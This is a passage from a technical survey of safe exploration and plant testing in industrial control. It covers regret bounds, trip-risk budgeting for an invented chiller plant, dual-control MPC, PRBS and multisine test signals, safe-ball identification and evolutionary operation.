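apart from logarithmic factors. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this across all similar plants, and that a very simple one attains it. The algorithm starts with a controller that is already known to keep the plant stable. It refits the model at intervals that double in length, applies the certainty-equivalent controller for the new model, and adds Gaussian noise to the input. The variance of the noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the interval's length.

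The heated tank, where added noise separates a from b, shows where the square root comes from. Noise of variance σ² over T steps costs an amount proportional to Tσ². It leaves a squared parameter error proportional to 1/(Tσ²). The loss per step is proportional to that squared error, so over T steps the loss is proportional to 1/σ². Leaving out the constants, the total is

Tσ² + 1/σ²

The regret is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. A run 100 times longer has only ten times the regret, so the average excess cost per step falls to a tenth.

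Cleverer exploration therefore cannot improve the growth rate for this class of plant. Simchowitz and Foster recount that an optimistic method had reached √T growth in 2011 but required heavy computation, and they describe Thompson sampling as computationally inefficient for LQR too. They also note that random exploration does much worse in reinforcement learning with discrete states, where the time it needs can grow exponentially because random actions seldom produce the sequence that leads to an informative state. Random exploration works better on a linear plant because small movements around one operating point can reveal all the plant's parameters. It is less suited to a chiller plant that behaves differently once a second machine starts, and the theorem does not cover such a plant.

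### Low regret does not rule out a trip

The LQR problem has no limits on the state, and Gaussian noise has no maximum. Suppose the chiller plant's controller has found 22 °C and keeps testing by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the setpoint every hour, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The extra power averages only 0.5 kW. The trip at 20 °C is four standard deviations away, so the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 32,000 in any one hour, but about 24% over the 8,760 hours of a year.

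Regret measured in energy would not reveal the problem. At the 20 °C trip point the plant uses 408 kW, which is less than it uses today at 26 °C, so an hour there would count as an improvement. In this example, the controller can keep the setpoint at or above 21 °C by clipping the noise at ±1 °C, which reduces the test signal's variance by only about 8%. The temperature can still overshoot the setpoint, so some margin is still needed.

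Limits on the expected value of a cost have the same weakness, because many good days can offset one very bad one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, replace the average with a condition that must hold at every step h of every episode:

J_h ≤ (1 + λ)·J_h† + h·b

Here J_h is the learner's cumulative cost so far, J_h† is what a trusted controller would have incurred under the same conditions, and λ and b set how much worse the learner may do. The learner cannot observe J_h† because the trusted controller is not running, so it uses known bounds on how strongly an action can affect costs and states to work out how far its actions can safely differ from the trusted controller's. Yang and colleagues give data-centre cooling as a motivating example, but they tested the method on scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions.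 The condition limits cumulative cost, and a brief drop in refrigerant pressure may add little to that total, so a plant would still need a separate limit on the pressure itself.

### The value of a test against its cost

In the invented plant, the best setpoint, 22 °C, saves 32 kW, or 280,320 kWh a year. If the controller searches in the wrong direction and spends a day at 28 °C, the plant draws 472 kW instead of 432 kW and wastes 960 kWh. Running at 22 °C would recover that in 30 hours, and 292 days at 28 °C would use up one year's saving. Wasted energy is therefore rarely a good reason to avoid a test in this plant.

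The trip is a different matter. Suppose the owner values one at 10 million kWh, or $1 million at ten cents per kWh. If L is that loss, p the added probability of a trip and G the gain, the search is worthwhile on average only if pL < G. The limit on p is 280,320/10,000,000, or about 2.8%. It has to cover the tests and also the rest of the year at the colder setpoint, where the margin is smaller. Dividing the search into steps gives a more useful answer:

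| Change in setpoint | Power saved (kW) | Saved in a year (kWh) | Largest worthwhile trip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 25 °C | 14 | 122,640 | 1.23% |
| 25 to 24 °C | 10 | 87,600 | 0.88% |
| 24 to 23 °C | 6 | 52,560 | 0.53% |
| 23 to 22 °C | 2 | 17,520 | 0.18% |
| Whole search | 32 | 280,320 | 2.80% |

The last degree brings the plant closest to the trip, but it justifies only about a seventh as much risk as the first. Stopping at 24 °C would achieve three-quarters of the saving and leave a margin of 80 kPa instead of 40 kPa.

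These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. If fouling will move the best setpoint after three months, the gain is only a quarter as large and the limit for the whole search falls to 0.7%. If a trip is only a nuisance, equivalent to losing 10,000 kWh, the search is worthwhile even if it causes several trips. Where a trip could injure someone, an owner should not trade that risk against electricity, and the acceptable probability has to come from a safety requirement.

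Experience alone cannot show that a probability is this small. After 100 tests without a trip, the trip probability could still be 3% per test at the usual 95% confidence level. Most of the evidence has to come from measured margins and knowledge of how the plant behaves.

### Predictive controllers that explore on purpose

Recent work has made approximate dual control fast enough to run online. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, start from the expected squared distance between the plant's next output y and the best operating point γ*, which nobody knows. It splits into two parts:

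E‖y − γ*‖² = ‖y − γ̄‖² + tr(Σ)

where γ̄ is the average estimate of the best point after the next reading and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the estimates. The first part is exploitation and the second is exploration, and no one has to choose a weight between them.

The controller keeps several competing estimates of the performance curve. For each candidate action, it predicts the next output and calculates how that reading would change each estimate. Suppose its estimates of the best chiller setpoint are 21, 23 and 25 °C. Holding 23 °C would match the average but might leave a variance of 2.5, for a score of 0 + 2.5 = 2.5. If a reading at 24 °C would cut the variance to 0.8, its score would be 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The controller would then choose 24 °C because its score is lower.

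Dong and colleagues tested the method by having it search for the most economical cruising speed of a simulated electric car. Its cumulative regret was 0.47, compared with 2.99 for an earlier version that followed the gradient of the same objective. Both versions explored, so the difference measures the benefit of solving the problem more accurately and is little evidence of the benefit of exploring. In another test, the controller ran on vehicle hardware connected to a simulated car and followed the best speed as it changed from 25 to 20 and then to 30 m/s. Each decision took at most 83 microseconds. The method plans only one step ahead, does not include state constraints, and does not yet have a proof of closed-loop stability.

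*Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) plans over several steps and includes limits on states and inputs. It also presents a version without active learning, which shows why ordinary MPC doesn't explore. That version treats the variance of its estimates as fixed during planning, so the variance is the same for every plan and doesn't affect the choice. The active version predicts how much each plan would narrow the range of possible parameters, so the variance differs between plans and affects which one it chooses. In a simulated solar installation under changing sunlight, the active version tracked the maximum power more accurately than the version without active learning and two conventional methods. However, the controller had to learn only the performance curve because it already knew how its inputs affected the plant, which is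 rarely the case in process plants.

A controller can also run tests that reduce uncertainty without improving control. According to *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020), methods that force excitation can probe too much once the uncertainty has fallen, and smaller parameter errors do not always improve control. For the chiller plant, measuring the power at 28 °C more precisely does not help choose a setpoint once it is clear that 24 °C uses less power. The paper instead proposes valuing a test by its effect on the worst-case control cost.

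Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, give exploration a budget. At each planning time, the controller has a backup plan that it has already verified as safe. It may run a test only if the test also passes the safety check and

cost so far + cost of finishing on the backup plan + extra cost of the test ≤ B

Among the tests that qualify, the controller picks the one with the largest predicted reduction in parameter uncertainty, with a penalty for long tests. If none qualifies, it stays on the backup plan. At 26 °C the chiller plant uses 10,368 kWh a day. With a daily budget of 10,500 kWh, a three-hour test predicted to draw an extra 40 kW would fit, but a four-hour one would not.

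The original version checks safety for every parameter value and disturbance within known bounds. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a version that checks a random sample of cases and accepts a small probability of failure. The paper's examples are a quadrotor and a racing car. Both versions assume constant parameters and perfect measurement of the state. The budget seems well suited to a plant because a manager can set it in money or kWh without understanding the model. However, it limits spending without establishing whether a test is worth its cost.

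### When to stop and when to start again

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, give a stopping rule that does not require the model to be accurate everywhere. Their controller calculates an optimistic value, the best performance under any plant model that still fits the data. It also calculates a pessimistic value, a performance it can reliably achieve using only actions that are safe under all those models. When the gap between the two is smaller than a chosen tolerance, it stops exploring, because the remaining uncertainty can no longer affect performance much. They prove that, with high probability, exploration ends after a finite number of rounds and violates no constraints. The proof requires a known safe region to start from, bounded noise and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be.

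In the chiller plant, the rule might end the search at 23 °C. Suppose the model predicts that the plant would use between 396 and 404 kW at 22 °C. Since the plant uses 402 kW at 23 °C, one more degree could save at most 6 kW, which justifies a trip probability of no more than 0.53%. If the controller cannot show that the risk is within that limit, it should stay at 23 °C.

A decision to stop exploring is valid only while the plant stays the same, which Prajapat and colleagues' proof and the LQR theorem both assume. But heat exchangers foul and feeds change, and the best setpoint moves with them. The noise in Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm keeps shrinking, so after a long run it would be too weak to reveal such a change quickly. Passive monitoring can detect a change but often cannot identify what changed. If the chiller plant's power at 22 °C rises from 400 to 408 kW, only another test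 can show whether the best setpoint has moved, say to 24 °C, or every setpoint now uses 8 kW more.

The test need not be immediate. In this plant, a setpoint that is d degrees from the best one wastes 2d² kW, so the waste is small at first but grows quickly as the best setpoint drifts. Suppose the drift is 0.5 °C a month and each new search wastes 960 kWh and finds the best setpoint exactly. Searching about every seven weeks then minimizes the average loss. If each search also carries a 0.01% chance of a trip, the expected loss per search rises by 1,000 kWh and the best interval becomes two months. At a 0.1% chance, it is about three and a half months.

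Sudden changes need a different response from gradual fouling. After a new feed or a major cleaning, old data may become misleading at once, so the controller should widen its uncertainty before choosing another action. Recalibrating a sensor can make even the current setpoint unsafe. If the condenser-water thermometer had been reading 1.1 °C too low, water recorded as 22 °C was really at 23.1 °C, with a margin of 62 kPa. Once a technician corrects the thermometer, the same 22 °C setpoint produces colder water than the plant has ever held, and the margin falls to 40 kPa. The controller should therefore restart from a warmer setpoint and correct the temperatures in its old records before using them to judge how close it can get to the trip.

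## Test signals that reveal the dynamics within limits

Once a plant's owner has decided that a test is worth running, an engineer has to choose the test signal, usually a series of steps, a switching sequence, a sum of sine waves or a random walk. With any of these, a larger signal is easier to distinguish from noise but brings the plant closer to its limits, and a longer test gives a more accurate model but disturbs production for longer.

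### Step tests

In a step test, the engineer moves one manipulated variable to a new value and holds it there until the plant settles. The response shows how long the plant takes to react, how quickly it then moves, and its gain, the final change in the process variable per unit of input. For many plants, a step of size Δu changes the output by roughly

K·Δu·(1 − e^(−(t−θ)/τ))

where K is the gain, θ the delay and τ the time constant.

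The heated tank with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 has a gain of 5 °C per heater unit and needs 28 time steps to complete 95% of its response. If disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per time step, the temperature has a standard deviation of about 0.23 °C with the heater setting held constant. If the temperature must stay within 2 °C of its usual value, reserving three of its standard deviations for disturbances leaves 1.3 °C for the test, so the largest permissible step is 0.26 units. A step of 0.2 units raises the temperature by 1 °C. If the engineer averages 100 settled readings before the step and 100 after it, the standard error of the gain is still 0.7 °C per unit, because neighbouring readings share much of the same noise. The engineer also needs a rough estimate of the gain to choose the step, which is one reason to begin with a small pre-test.

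In the traditional refinery test described by Zhu (2002) in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, engineers step each input by hand, one at a time, around the clock. The process variables are in open loop, so no feedback controller corrects them. Six three-hour steps on each of 19 inputs would take 342 hours, or just over 14 days. Zhu says tests of a large unit usually take 15 to 20 days. Engineers learn a lot by watching the responses, but each step leaves the product off target until someone reverses it, and moving one input at a time provides little information about how the inputs act together.

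### Binary sequences

A pseudo-random binary sequence (PRBS) switches an input between two levels in an order that looks random but is fixed in advance. A row of N memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, generates it. At every tick, the last cell's bit becomes the output, the other bits shift one place, and a new bit calculated from some of the old ones enters at the front. For example, three cells that all start at 1 can produce the repeating sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. In general, the sequence lasts 2ᴺ − 1 ticks before it repeats, and its longest pulse lasts N ticks.

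The short pulses reveal fast dynamics and the long ones reveal the gain. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, therefore require the longest pulse to outlast the plant's rise time t_R, and the test to include at least one full sequence. If each tick lasts p sampling intervals of length T, the first condition is

p·N·T > t_R

For a plant with a 60-minute rise time, sampled every five minutes, a test signal that can switch at every sample (p = 1) needs a 13-cell shift register, and the sequence takes 28 days. If the signal can switch only at every fourth sample (p = 4), four cells are enough and the sequence takes five hours, which leaves time to repeat it and average out noise. Slower switching reveals less about fast behaviour, and Landau and colleagues recommend keeping p at 4 or below.

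The amplitude is constant, so the engineer knows exactly how much the signal will stress the valve or fan. The signal should move the output more than the noise does, but a large amplitude may take the plant outside the range where a linear model holds. Generalised binary noise is similar but switches at random times with a chosen average interval. Under Zhu's simple rules for this signal, doubling the amplitude or making the test four times as long halves the model's error. Doubling the average interval halves the error for slow behaviour but doubles it for fast behaviour.

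Engineers can move many inputs at once by giving each its own sequence, because the sequences are nearly uncorrelated. At one crude oil unit, a 14-day step test produced a model whose controller performed poorly. A second campaign moved 13 of the 19 inputs with binary noise in two tests totalling four days. It caused no quality problems and led to a controller that worked well. Zhu also worked for the company that sells the testing software. Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) reports a similar time saving from a user of the same software, a refinery in North Dakota that tested 21 inputs in four days instead of 21 days. Engineers there agreed on the size of each move with the operators and checked the model every six hours. They also recommended letting operators reduce or block a move.

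### Multisine signals and random walks

A multisine adds together sine waves of chosen frequencies:

u(k) = λ·Σ √(2αᵢ)·cos(ωᵢkT + φᵢ)

Here k counts the samples, λ scales the whole signal, αᵢ sets the power at frequency ωᵢ, and the phase φᵢ sets when that wave peaks. In *Constrained Multisine Inputs for Plant-Friendly Identification of Chemical Processes*, Rivera, Braun and Mittelmann (2002) choose frequencies between 1/(β·τ_high) and α/τ_low. The terms τ_high and τ_low are the highest and lowest estimates of the plant's main time constant, and α and β are safety factors.

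*CR-IDENT* (Lee and Rivera, 2006) applies this rule to a simulated distillation column with time constants between 15 and 194 minutes. With α = 2 and β = 3, the waves have periods from 47 minutes to 61 hours. One cycle of the signal takes 916 samples at eight-minute intervals, or about five days.

The phases don't change how much power the signal has at each frequency, so for a linear plant they have little effect on what the test reveals. They have a large effect on how roughly it treats the plant. If all the waves peak together, the input makes a few violent swings. Engineers measure this by the crest factor, the signal's peak divided by its root-mean-square value. It is 1 for a signal that switches between equal and opposite levels and 1.41 for a single sine wave. Rivera and colleagues compared phase choices for a simulated plant with a gain of 1 and a delay and time constant of three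 minutes each:

| How the phases were chosen | Input crest factor | Largest input move | Input range | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 2.80 | 1.62 | −1.64 to 1.75 | −1.05 to 1.00 |
| Lowest input crest factor | 1.22 | 1.10 | −0.76 to 0.76 | −0.69 to 0.68 |
| Same, with moves limited to 0.52 | 1.54 | 0.52 | −0.96 to 0.96 | −0.67 to 0.72 |
| Lowest output crest factor | 2.81 | 1.57 | −1.52 to 1.76 | −0.49 to 0.49 |

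All four signals have the same power spectrum. With the moves limited to a third of what the standard formula produced, the output still swung less. The last design disturbs the product least, but it uses the valve heavily and requires a plant model before the test begins.

Rivera and colleagues call a test "plant-friendly" if it yields a suitable model in an acceptable time while inputs and outputs stay within limits that the user sets. To achieve this, Lee, Rivera and Mittelmann (2003) advise keeping the test short, keeping actuators away from their limits, restricting the size of each move, and holding the controlled variables near their setpoints. These aims conflict with identification theory, which favours long tests with large signals.

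A random walk, like the one Google's engineers used on their server floor, reveals a lot about gains but less about fast dynamics, and it covers the operating range slowly. If each change is uniform between −Δ and Δ, the typical distance from the start after n moves is Δ√(n/3). With Δ equal to 1% of the range, 360 moves typically shift the input by only about 11% of the range. The walk can also stay near one end of its range and keep the product off target for hours.

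### Testing with the loop closed

An engineer can leave the existing controller on and add the test signal to its setpoint or output. Zhu describes both kinds of test on the same distillation column, whose tray temperature had to stay within a 6 °C range in normal operation.

The open-loop test lasted 55 hours. The tray temperature varied over about 20 °C, an operator had to intervene to bring it back, and the column later flooded (liquid backed up inside it). Control based on the resulting model was unsatisfactory. In the second test, a PI controller held the tray temperature by adjusting the steam, while binary noise varied the temperature setpoint and two other inputs. Over 53 hours the temperature stayed within a 7 °C range, even though production planning forced a 20% cut in feed halfway through. The controller based on the new model stayed in service. Zhu acknowledges that the first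 test's signals were too large, so smaller open-loop signals might have reduced the difference between the two tests' results.

In *Conferencia Daniel Rivera*, Rivera describes feedback as "eating away" at the excitation. With the controller u = −0.4x running, adding one unit to the tank's heater raises the temperature by 1.7 °C instead of 5 °C, because the controller cancels two-thirds of the added heat. Feedback makes the input depend on past disturbances, so simple model types give biased estimates, however long the test, unless the model also describes the disturbances.

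Closed-loop tests are especially useful when two inputs nearly cancel each other. In *A Receding Horizon Approach to Input Design for Closed Loop Identification*, Patwardhan and Gopaluni simulate a high-purity distillation column whose outputs respond 142 times more strongly to one combination of inputs than to another. Moving the inputs independently excites mostly the strong combination. In their open-loop test, the four estimated gains were each 13% to 21% too small. These errors changed the sign of the gain matrix's determinant, from −0.027 in the true plant to +0.018 in the estimate, so a controller that inverts the matrix to choose its moves could push the inputs the wrong way.

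### Optimal input design under output limits

An engineer can calculate which inputs will reveal the most about the plant's dynamics instead of choosing a standard signal. The calculation starts from the matrix XᵀX, whose eigenvalues measure how much the data vary in each direction. A D-optimal test maximises the product of the eigenvalues, an E-optimal test maximises the smallest one, an A-optimal test minimises the sum of their reciprocals, and a T-optimal test maximises the sum of the eigenvalues.

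Patwardhan and Gopaluni propose a way to do this with MPC software, which many plants already have. They reverse the controller's objective, so that it maximises the outputs' distance from their setpoints and the size of the input moves, subject to the usual limits. They prove that, with suitable settings, this is T-optimal for a common class of small linear models. In the simulated column, the method excited the weak combination of inputs and recovered the correct sign.

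T-optimality is risky as the only criterion. Under it, a test with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 scores higher than one with 40 and 40, although the first leaves one direction almost unexplored. The output limits are a more serious problem because the MPC enforces them using predictions from the model that the test is supposed to improve. If the true gain is twice the estimate, the output moves twice as far as planned. The review *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) still lists as an open question how to optimise the inputs while ensuring that the learned model has the properties a controller needs.

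### Growing a ball of safe actions

Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, allow for the error in the model while it is still being learned. They worked at Google and had data-centre cooling in mind. Their plant is linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + noise

The noise is Gaussian, the controller measures every state variable, and the matrices A and B are unknown. Each safety limit is a maximum for one process variable and must hold at every step of a run.

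The method starts from a nominal safe action, which keeps the plant within its limits when the controller applies it continuously. In a data centre this could be high fan speed and high water flow, which is expensive but keeps the servers cool. The controller cannot learn what other actions would do by applying only this one, so the algorithm also needs a small ball of actions around the nominal one that is already known to be safe.

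The controller explores inside that ball and fits A and B by least squares. It then calculates how wrong the fit could be. With probability of about 1 − α, the total error, meaning the square root of the summed squared errors in all the entries of A and B, is less than

ε = σ·√( d·F⁻¹(1 − α/d) / (n·λ_min(Q)) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d the number of state variables and n the number of data points. F⁻¹ is the inverse of the chi-squared distribution function, with one degree of freedom for each state variable and each input. Q is XᵀX/n, so λ_min(Q) is the average squared variation per step in the least-explored direction. Quadrupling the amount of data halves ε, and so does doubling every variation. The formula comes from large-sample theory and uses estimates of σ and Q, so it is an approximation when data are scarce.

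The true plant should therefore lie in a ball of radius ε around the estimated model. To check one step, the controller finds the model in this ball that predicts the highest value of the limited variable. If Aₗ and Bₗ are the rows of the estimated matrices for that variable, the worst prediction is

Aₗx + Bₗu + ε·‖(x, u)‖

For the tank at x = 1 °C and u = 0.5, with ε = 0.1, the estimated model predicts 1.15 °C and the worst model predicts 1.26 °C.

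Checking limits only one step ahead can miss a later violation, as Lu and colleagues show with a small example. A process variable has a limit of 1 and stands at 0.5. An action lowers it to 0.25 at the next step but raises a second variable, which has no limit, to 1. One step later, the process variable reaches 1.125 regardless of what the controller does. Similarly, heat stored in a plant's metal can reach the product after the heater has been turned down.

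The algorithm therefore checks whole runs. For a ball of actions with radius δ, it searches for the combination of model and action sequence that pushes the process variable highest. If that peak stays below the limit, it doubles δ and tries again. Once a ball fails, it narrows the range to find the largest δ that passes. The controller may then apply any sequence of actions from that ball, including a PRBS or a random walk, without further checks.

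The tank shows how the two balls are related. Suppose the estimates are correct, the nominal action is zero, and the expected temperature may rise by at most 2 °C over any length of time.

| Bound on model error, ε | Largest safe heater move, δ |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.40 |

At ε = 0.10, a could be as large as 1, in which case heat would build up without limit. Suppose experience has shown that moves of 0.08 are safe, and the heater switches at random between −0.08 and 0.08. With 95% confidence, ε falls to 0.05 after about 3,700 steps. The controller can then use moves of 0.20, and another 3,100 steps bring ε down to 0.02. With moves of 0.08 throughout, reaching 0.02 would take 23,400 steps in total.

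The safety check has two weaknesses. First, a computer cannot solve the search over models and actions exactly, and Lu and colleagues' provable upper bound on the worst case was too loose to be useful, so they use repeated local searches. A violation found this way shows that the ball is unsafe, but the searches can miss violations. Second, their experiments test safety "in expectation", meaning that only the average prediction must respect the limit. If the tank's average temperature were exactly at the limit of 2 °C above normal, noise would push it over about half the time. The paper also defines a stricter version that adds a margin for noise.

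### What the Google experiments found

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fan coil, one of the units that cool a server floor, using a modified version of a model from a Google data centre. The model had five state variables, two inputs (fan speed and water flow), one process variable subject to limits, and 30-second steps. Each run lasted 20 steps, or ten minutes.

In one experiment, the algorithm had the correct model and only ε varied. The safe ball shrank fastest when ε first rose above zero. At ε = 0.0425, about 2.15% of the size of the model, the ball's radius was 0.24. Above that error, only the nominal action remained. Such a low tolerance is a serious restriction for a plant whose initial model is 10% or 20% wrong.

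The other experiment compared exploration in one growing ball with exploration in up to 14. To create new balls, the algorithm picked points on the surface of an existing ball and calculated how far it could safely move around each. It updated the model after every 100 runs. The results after 1,000 runs, or 20,000 data points, were:

| Exploration | Calculated bound ε | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
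| One ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

Since n was the same, the formula implies that using several balls made λ_min about 1.9 times as large. The error bounds were conservative, at four to five times the model's actual errors. The results cover model error and the growth of the balls but not how often noisy runs crossed the limit.

Collecting 20,000 points from one fan coil would take almost seven days. Lu and colleagues point out that a data centre could test many units at once and would not need an accurate model everywhere. However, every run started from the same state. Doing this on a real data centre floor would mean applying the nominal action between runs until conditions settle. The slowest part of this model takes 28 steps to decay to 5%, which is longer than a run, so resetting could more than double the collection time.

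### How risk builds up over repeated runs

The stricter guarantee limits the chance of a violation in one run to γ, and Lu and colleagues warn that the risk compounds over repeated runs. If γ is 0.1% and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs is 63%. Keeping that chance near 1% would require a γ of about 0.001%. They expect the practical risk to be lower because real noise, unlike Gaussian noise, is usually small and bounded. That assumption is reasonable for sensor noise but less so for a pump failure or a sudden change in server load.

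An error in the model does not average out in this way, because if the true plant lies outside the ε-ball, every run before the next update may rely on the same false assurance. The experiment included ten updates by the 20,000th data point, each at 95% confidence. Without further analysis, we can say only that there was at most a 50% chance of at least one ball excluding the true plant. The actual chance is probably much lower, since successive estimates share most of their data.

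The bound assumes that some linear model is exactly right, so ε keeps shrinking as data accumulate. If the plant is nonlinear, even the best linear model has an error that more data cannot remove, and the calculated ball may become too large.

### Learning random dynamics without a linear model

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, drop the linearity assumption. They consider plants that move smoothly but with continual random disturbances whose strength may depend on the state. They estimate the probability distribution of the state at each moment under each control plan, instead of estimating A and B.

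The method needs one plan that is known to be safe and one that ends where the plant can be reset. It runs a plan several times from the same starting conditions and estimates the distribution of outcomes. It uses these estimates to predict how likely each untried plan is to be in the safe region and how likely it is to end where a reset is possible. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from both probabilities and keeps only the plans for which both are still high enough. It tries the most uncertain of these plans next, and stops when the largest remaining uncertainty falls below a tolerance η.

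Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every plan the method selects meets the safety and reset requirements. Their safety requirement applies to each instant separately, so it is weaker than Lu and colleagues' condition on whole runs. A plan could be safe with 90% probability at every moment and still leave the safe region at some point in far more than 10% of runs.

The proof also requires a lot of data. For a sufficiently smooth plant, the number of plans tried grows at most as 1/η³, and the number of repeat runs per plan must grow as the cube of the number of plans. Halving η could then mean eight times as many plans and 512 times as many repeats of each. These are worst-case rates, but they would be discouraging for a plant where one run takes an hour. Resetting may also be impossible. The paper notes that a batch reactor can often return to its starting conditions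 only before irreversible reactions begin.

The experiment simulated an object moving in a plane, with strong random disturbances in one area. The algorithm tried 1,000 plans at each of several safety levels. Its mean squared error in predicting the safety probability was 0.002 with no safety requirement and 0.70 with a required probability of 90%. The error covers the whole range of plans, most of which the algorithm never tried under the 90% requirement. Its predicted safety probability falls towards zero far from the data, so it tends to treat unfamiliar plans as unsafe.

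### What must be known before the first move

Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, return to linear plants but do not require a known safe action or informative data. They assume that the plant is stable and start with a Gaussian prior, a probability distribution that describes how engineers believe the plant responds to an input. At each step, the controller chooses inputs that balance control performance against information gained and keep the predicted outputs within limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

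They limit the build-up of risk by making δ smaller after each model update. Allowances of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on never add up to more than 1%, however long the test lasts. The safety requirement becomes stricter as the controller learns more, so its moves need not become more conservative. But the guarantee depends on the prior. If engineers are too confident about a gain that fouling has since changed, the first moves may already be unsafe.

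| Method | Type of plant | Known at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Stable, linear, Gaussian noise | A safe action and a small safe ball around it |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Smooth, with random disturbances | A safe plan, a way to reset, and a limit on how irregular the plant is |
| Liu and Khosravi | Stable, linear, Gaussian noise | A sound prior for the plant's response |
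| Prajapat and colleagues | Nonlinear, bounded noise | A safe region and a limit on how irregular the plant is |

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents a fifth method. It needs an approximate linear model and a controller that stabilises that model, and then learns the nonlinear behaviour that the linear model misses.

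A plant's present settings may not satisfy Lu and colleagues' requirement, even though they have kept the plant running, because the model has no separate term for weather or load. An action that keeps a server floor cool on a mild night may fail on a hot afternoon. The engineer has to either choose a nominal action that is safe in the worst conditions expected during the test or restrict the test to conditions in which the nominal action has already worked.

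## Finding better setpoints by small moves

A controller can look for a cheaper setpoint without first modelling the whole plant. It makes a small move, compares the cost before and after, and continues in the same direction if the cost fell. Production continues throughout, because each move is small enough to keep the product within specification. But small moves have small effects, which the controller has to distinguish from the ordinary variation in its readings.

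### Step size and testing time

Suppose the invented chiller plant's hourly average power varies around P(s) with a standard deviation σ of 5 kW, independently from one hour to the next. A controller that spends n hours at each of two setpoints gets two averages, each with variance σ²/n. The standard error of their difference is

√(2σ²/n)

A true difference of Δ kW equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

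n = 8σ²/Δ²

With σ = 5 kW, n is 200/Δ². Averaging reduces noise only by the square root of the testing time, so an effect half as large needs a test four times as long. For small steps, the effect is roughly proportional to the step size, so halving the step also quadruples the testing time.

| Move (°C) | Power saved (kW) | Hours needed at each setpoint | Margin given up (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
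| 26 to 25.8 | 3.12 | 20.5 | 4 |
| 26 to 25 | 14 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 25 to 24 | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 24 to 23 | 6 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 23 to 22 | 2 | 50 | 20 |

Confirming the saving from the 1 °C move from 26 °C takes just over one hour at each setpoint, or two hours if the controller works in whole hours. The 0.2 °C move reduces the margin much less but takes 21 hours at each setpoint, nearly two days in total. Small steps become impractical near the optimum because the curve is flat there. A move from 23 to 22.8 °C saves 0.72 kW, which would take about a month to confirm.

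Real tests take longer than the formula predicts. When the true effect equals two standard errors, the measured difference falls short of the threshold half the time, and raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about twice as many hours. Load and weather also drift, so neighbouring hours are not independent. Running the setpoints in the order 26, 25, 25, 26 cancels the effect of a steady drift, but every switch adds a settling period whose readings the controller must discard.

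### Evolutionary operation

Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed that a factory should produce both a product and information about how to improve it. His method, usually called EVOP, was simple enough for plant staff to carry out by hand. They choose two or three settings and run the plant at slightly higher and lower values of each, in every combination, often with the current operating point in the middle. They repeat this cycle of runs until an effect is clearly distinguishable from the noise, then move the operating point in the better direction and begin a new phase there.

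In the chiller plant, the staff could test condenser-water setpoints of 25.5 and 26.5 °C at each of two pump speeds, slightly below and slightly above the present speed. With the centre point, a cycle has five one-hour runs. The effect of the setpoint is the average of the two readings at 26.5 °C minus the average of the two at 25.5 °C. The same four readings, grouped by pump speed, give the effect of the pump. After r cycles, the standard error of each effect is σ/√r. The setpoint's effect is 16 kW, which is more than three standard errors after one cycle. If the higher pump speed adds 4 kW, the staff need seven cycles, or 35 hours, to detect it.

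Checking the results after every cycle raises the chance of a false alarm. When there is no true effect, a single check against the two-standard-error threshold gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, but five checks raise the chance to about 13%. In EVOP a false alarm usually leads only to a small move in the wrong direction, which later cycles can reverse, but the error matters more when that move brings the plant closer to a trip.

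EVOP stays within constraints by keeping a reserve, called back-off, between the planned operating points and the real limit. If the chiller plant's owner wants at least 30 kPa in reserve for measurement error, overshoot and changes in the weather, no test point may go below 21.5 °C. Small moves help enforce this rule because the staff can read the pressure margin as they go. The margin is 130 kPa at 26.5 °C and 110 kPa at 25.5 °C, so they can expect to lose about 20 kPa with the next degree. Extrapolating this way is much safer over one degree than over five.

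The clearest industrial result comes from enzyme production, where Kvist and Thyregod (2005), in *Using Evolutionary Operation to Improve Yield in Biotechnological Processes*, applied EVOP to a full-scale fermentation at a large Danish company and raised the yield by 45%. Conditions that are best in a laboratory often give lower yields in a production tank, so the process may have started far from its optimum. A plant that engineers have tuned for years would have less to gain.

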